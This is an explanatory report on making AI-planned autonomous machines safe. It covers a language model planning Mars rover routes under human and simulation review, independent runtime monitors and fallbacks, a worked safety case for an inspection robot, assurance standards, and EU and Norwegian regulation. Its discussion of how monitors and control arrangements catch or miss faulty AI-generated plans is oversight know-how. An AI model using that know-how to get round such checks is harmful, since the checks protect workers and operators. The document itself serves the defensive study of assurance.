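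JPL could therefore be confident in the drives without having much confidence in Claude. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a boulder, the simulation or a human planner would probably have caught it, and AutoNav might have steered round it. The protections also had different weaknesses. AutoNav uses the shape of the ground to judge whether a path is safe, but smooth sand can trap a rover, as it trapped Spirit in 2009. Human review was most valuable for this kind of hazard, and the engineers' correction concerned sand.

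The two drives are weak evidence of how reliable Claude would be without these checks, because two successes are compatible with a high failure rate and the engineers had edited the route before the rover drove it. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but that figure comes from the company that sells Claude, and it will hold only if the review stays as quick as the planning.

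### When there is no time for the check

Perseverance could sit still while people on Earth looked at the pictures, but a drilling rig's temporary safe state may last only a few tens of seconds. SafeInferCom's fastest method took nearly two minutes per plan on average, and almost five minutes in the slowest 5% of cases. Wu and colleagues' image software took almost three minutes to describe a scene. Faster computers will shorten these times, and a validator like VAL can already check many plans in under a second. Human review will be harder to speed up, because a person has to look at the images and notice details like the sand ripples.

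Engineers can do part of the checking in advance. At the start of a shift, they could verify a few plans for the inspection robot, such as going home or waiting in a particular bay, and the charge each one needs. During the shift, the language model would only choose among the plans whose conditions still hold. A poor choice might then result in a missed inspection, but would be less likely to result in the loss of the robot. The language model could still use what the supervisor tells it about scaffolding, but it couldn't invent a new plan.

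They can also limit the language model to judging what is in front of the machine. In *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model rates how drivable the ground looks in a camera image, and a conventional planner then finds the quickest path. The model can rate kinds of terrain that nobody listed in advance. But if it mistakes loose sand for firm ground, the planner will send the rover across the sand at speed.

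Both arrangements still need a monitor that doesn't depend on the language model. The inspection robot's rule to turn back after 13.75 minutes on a slow drive uses only the charge and the time, so it works the same way however the plan was made.

A monitor can replace the engineer who spotted the ripples only if a sensor on the machine detects that kind of hazard. For hazards that only people can recognise, the machine must be able to wait until they have looked. If it can't wait, its operators shouldn't let it carry out a new plan from a language model, however good the model's record on problems that somebody had time to check.

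## Can safety cases and regulation give users confidence they cannot gain themselves?

The inspection robot's supervisor can't rerun a proof, repeat a test campaign or read the monitor's code, whether the plan comes from a classical planner or a language model. Someone else has to do that work and explain why the result is good enough. They usually do so in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

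Some industries already expect a safety case. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit one for approval. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), carmakers need one to comply with ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in vehicle electronics.

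### A safety case for the inspection robot

A safety case starts with one main claim, splits it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also states the operating conditions under which the claims hold. A good one lists *defeaters*, which are doubts that would invalidate a claim if true.

Suppose a stranded robot could block an escape route. The safety case's main claim is that the robot will never run out of charge on its way to or from valve A. The stated conditions are that the robot makes one trip a night and that its battery has passed its monthly test.

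| Part | Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Each leg takes 10 to 14 minutes, and the dock is free on return | 200 logged drives | Blocked passage; second robot |
| Plan | The robot inspects only if it can then drive home slowly with 10 units left | Proof that it never inspects with fewer than 43 units | Any error in the model |
| Monitor | The robot heads home while it can still arrive with 10 units | Tests with drives slowed on purpose | Gauge that reads too high; passage that closes behind the robot |
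| Fallback | A robot that heads home reaches its dock and recharges | Trial returns from several points | Second robot on the dock |

The argument has two independent lines:

(model ∧ plan) ∨ (monitor ∧ fallback) ⇒ the main claim.

Scaffolding in the passage defeats the model claim, and the plan claim fails too because its proof used the 14-minute limit. The monitor doesn't use that limit, so it still gets the robot home with its reserve. The main claim still holds, even though nobody listed this event, because one line of argument doesn't depend on the broken assumption.

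An occupied dock is worse because both lines assume that the dock is free, so they fail together. The robot then has 20 minutes of charge left for waiting. The plant could repair the argument by adding a fallback claim that someone always reaches the robot within 20 minutes of its return, and supporting it with timed call-outs. If nobody is on site at night, the call-outs will show that the claim is false before a robot gets stranded.

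An easier option for the vendor is to add "no building work on the route and no other robots" to the operating conditions. The safety case is then correct, but it doesn't cover the nights with building work or other robots, when the supervisor most needs assurance. The supervisor also has to check every extra condition before each trip. A user should therefore read the conditions first and ask who checks them and how.

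### Guidance for events that nobody listed

The University of York publishes SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method for building such arguments. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) explain in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that SACE works alongside AMLAS, a York method for components that use machine learning. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an iterative, eight-stage process for systems in "complex but known" surroundings.

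Developers who follow SACE define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios within it and decide how the system must behave to stay safe. In a later stage, they must show how the system will detect that it has left this context and what it will do next. A timer is enough for the scaffolding, but an occupied dock would need something extra, such as the radio signal suggested earlier.

Other guidance deals with the same problem in different ways.

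| Guidance | Written for | What developers do about unforeseen situations |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | Autonomous systems in many industries | Show how the system detects them and responds |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles and similar products | Track surprises in use and revise the safety case |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles in which nothing is faulty | Search for unknown hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
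| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | Little, unless a fault causes the situation |

Under UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, developers write a safety case that covers a long list of topics, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular design or set of tests. Developers also choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements of whether each claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use.

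ISO 21448 covers cases such as a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. It is closer to the scaffolding problem than ISO 26262 is, since nothing on the robot is broken. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. None of these ISO documents applies to a robot in a plant. The closest match may be VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German rule for autonomous systems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says the rule addresses systems within the scope of the EU's machinery law.

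That workshop report also found that specialists disagreed about how central safety cases should be. NASA researchers considered them the most suitable basis for certifying increasingly autonomous aircraft, while the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning didn't mention them.

### CSI:Cobot, a robot that works beside people

The CSI:Cobot project applied this approach to manufacturing with *cobots*, industrial robots that share their workspace with people. The researchers designed a safety controller for a work cell based on one at a real company, as the University of Sheffield's *Planning* explains.

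They began with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways in which someone could get hurt and leads to a set of safety requirements. One hazard is a worker who walks into the cell unexpectedly. The controller then has four jobs:

1. Recognise the event through the cell's tracking system.
2. Switch the robot and the other machines to a mode that is safe in that situation.
3. Warn the worker.
4. Switch back once the danger has passed, so that the task can continue.

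These are much the same jobs as the inspection robot's monitor and fallback have, with the addition of a safe way to resume.

The main evidence that the controller meets its requirements comes from *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates the chance that the modelled people, robot and controller ever reach a harmful state. To take invented figures, suppose the tracker misses one intrusion in 1,000, and the switch to a safe mode fails once in 10,000 times. The chance that an intrusion leaves a worker next to a moving robot is

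0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011.

This passes if the chance must be below 0.002. Suppose someone then stacks boxes in front of a sensor, so the tracker misses one intrusion in 100. The real chance rises to about 0.01, five times the limit, but the model checker would still report a pass because its input hasn't changed.

The safety case therefore needs separate evidence about the tracker. This is harder to get because the project used machine learning to detect people in images. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tool classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but performed significantly worse on other images.

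Preston and colleagues reviewed CSI:Cobot and 21 other projects that York's programme had supported, from farm robots to drones in a mine. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, had used a method for studying the whole work system, including the people, tasks and organisation around the software. Its researchers used observations and interviews. For the inspection robot, a few interviews would have taken far less work than another proof about the battery, and would probably have revealed both the contractors' scaffolding and the second robot that uses the dock.

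### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the plant that runs the inspection robot is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system. Developers of *high-risk* AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and must give deployers the information they need to use them properly. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents, and tell workers that the system is in use.

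None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It also took machinery out of their direct scope, so the duties for deployers may never apply directly to most machinery.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation applies |
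| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses listed in the AI Act, such as some in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in other regulated products; equivalent requirements for machinery are due |

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the last of these dates. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and quality management. The Omnibus also lists the articles on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

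Article 26 is not on that list. A manufacturer will have to build a robot that people can oversee, but nothing on the list requires the plant using it to appoint someone competent to oversee it. Older EU rules on work equipment still bind employers, but they were not written with autonomous planners in mind.

Trade unions object to the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They argue that workers now have to wait for protection that the AI Act would have given them directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, is less critical. Its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than abolishing them, but says the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

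In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards to show that they comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

The AI requirements might not apply to the inspection robot at all. An AI system in a machine generally counts as high-risk only if it is a *safety component* or the machine itself, and only if the law requires an outside body to assess the machine. The European Union now defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that only automates a task or makes it more convenient has no safety function under this definition. A vendor could argue that the planner only automates a patrol, and that its failures endanger nobody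 because the monitor catches them. The monitor does have a safety function, but a simple rule for turning back probably isn't AI, so neither part would be high-risk. This argument is defensible if the monitor really is independent of the planner, which the vendor would need to show in the safety case.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply to the robot either way, and it includes a requirement specifically for autonomous mobile machines. According to a white paper by HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, and the requirement also concerns stopping it safely from a distance. The regulation requires this information to alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations. Supervisors need these alerts, but the robot can send them only for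 situations it can detect, which leaves out the occupied dock.

HMS Networks also warns that a plant can become the legal manufacturer if it adds a machine to an existing system and a risk analysis finds new or greater hazards. The plant then has to meet the manufacturer's requirements for the whole system. A plant manager who connects a second robot to the same dock could therefore become responsible for the safety argument as well.

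### How Norway regulates control rooms offshore

Norway's offshore regulator focuses on the people who have to step in. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) report that the regulator's rules require ISO 11064, a standard for designing control rooms around the people who work in them. They also cite a British finding that companies became permanently more willing to consider human factors where regulations required it.

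Johnsen and Park think the AI Act's idea of human oversight is too weak, because a design that allows someone to intervene doesn't ensure that they can do so in time. They observe that people can need 10 minutes to notice a crisis, understand it and respond correctly. Safe Mode Management, the drilling fallback described earlier, only has to hold a rig for a few tens of seconds. A system could therefore have every screen and button the law requires and still hand over control about nine minutes before the driller is ready to respond.

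### Do safety cases make anyone safer?

Nobody seems to have compared similar machines with and without safety cases. Britain has required safety cases for offshore installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and changed other rules in the same period, so nobody could attribute any later improvement to safety cases alone.

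There is clearer evidence that a bad safety case can do harm. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years and had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined the work.

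*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias among four common criticisms of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. The other criticisms are that developers get too little guidance on building a good argument, that the value of a safety case depends on the regulatory culture around it, and that safety cases deal poorly with uncertainty.

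Independent review is the usual remedy, and it helps most if the reviewer's job is to break the argument. "Find a night on which this robot gets stranded" is a better instruction than "check that this argument is sound", because a reviewer given the second may never think about the dock. In practice, review is often weaker. The 2025 work on security assurance cases, which use the same kind of argument, found a notable lack of quality assurance for them in the research literature.

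Nobody seems to have tested whether reading a safety case makes people better at judging when to rely on a system. It may not, because explanations made people in the used-car study follow wrong advice as well as right advice, and a safety case is a long explanation of why a system should be considered safe. A supervisor would probably learn more from two pages of operating conditions and unresolved doubts than from the whole document.

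Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the vendor, who knows the system best but also wants to sell it. An outside assessor can ask for failed tests as well as successful ones, and can repeat a sample, but an assessor paid by the vendor has a reason to be agreeable. Incident reports from users are a useful check because the vendor doesn't produce them. However, they depend on people's willingness to write them, and SINTEF found that drilling crews rarely or never report the functions they work around. Johnsen and Park recommend the approach that aviation calls *just culture*, under which people are punished for gross negligence but not for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience.

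### After an update

A safety case describes one version of a system, but software changes often. The software on the drilling rig that Norway's regulator audited in 2021 had been changed about 300 times. Reviewing the whole safety case after every change would be impractical, so developers need to know which claims each change affects.

| Change to the inspection robot | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
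| New version of the planner | Plan |
| New battery gauge | Plan, monitor |
| Second robot that uses the same dock | Model, fallback |

This is one attraction of aviation's runtime-assurance standard, since the evidence for the monitor and the fallback can still hold when the planner is replaced. The table also shows why a plant can't leave updates to the vendor, since it is the plant that buys the second robot.

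*ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing a system around a safety case that changes with it, and moving some of the checking from design to operation. Its example is an autonomous underwater vehicle whose safety controller has a formal model and whose safety case includes formal verification as evidence.

The law may, however, discourage vendors from improving older systems. Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI systems already on the market when the AI Act's rules take effect can generally stay there without meeting those rules, unless their design changes significantly. This spares vendors from certifying old products again, but it also gives them a reason to put off any improvement that would count as a significant change.

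Operating data can show that a claim has gone out of date even when the software hasn't changed. The robot's 200 logged drives support the claim that fewer than 1.5% of drives fall outside the range of 10 to 14 minutes. Suppose four of the next 70 do. If the true rate were 1.5%, four or more would fall outside the range only about 2% of the time, so the plant should stop relying on the model claim and find out what has changed. The plant could set this threshold in advance as a safety performance indicator, and keep the robot at its dock if four drives in any 70 fall outside the range, until someone has investigated.

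The indicator would never reveal the problem at the dock in advance, because drive times stay normal until the night a second robot is in the way. A technician is more likely to give the warning, after seeing the other robot leave the dock a minute before the inspection robot returns, but someone must first have told the technician that this is worth reporting.
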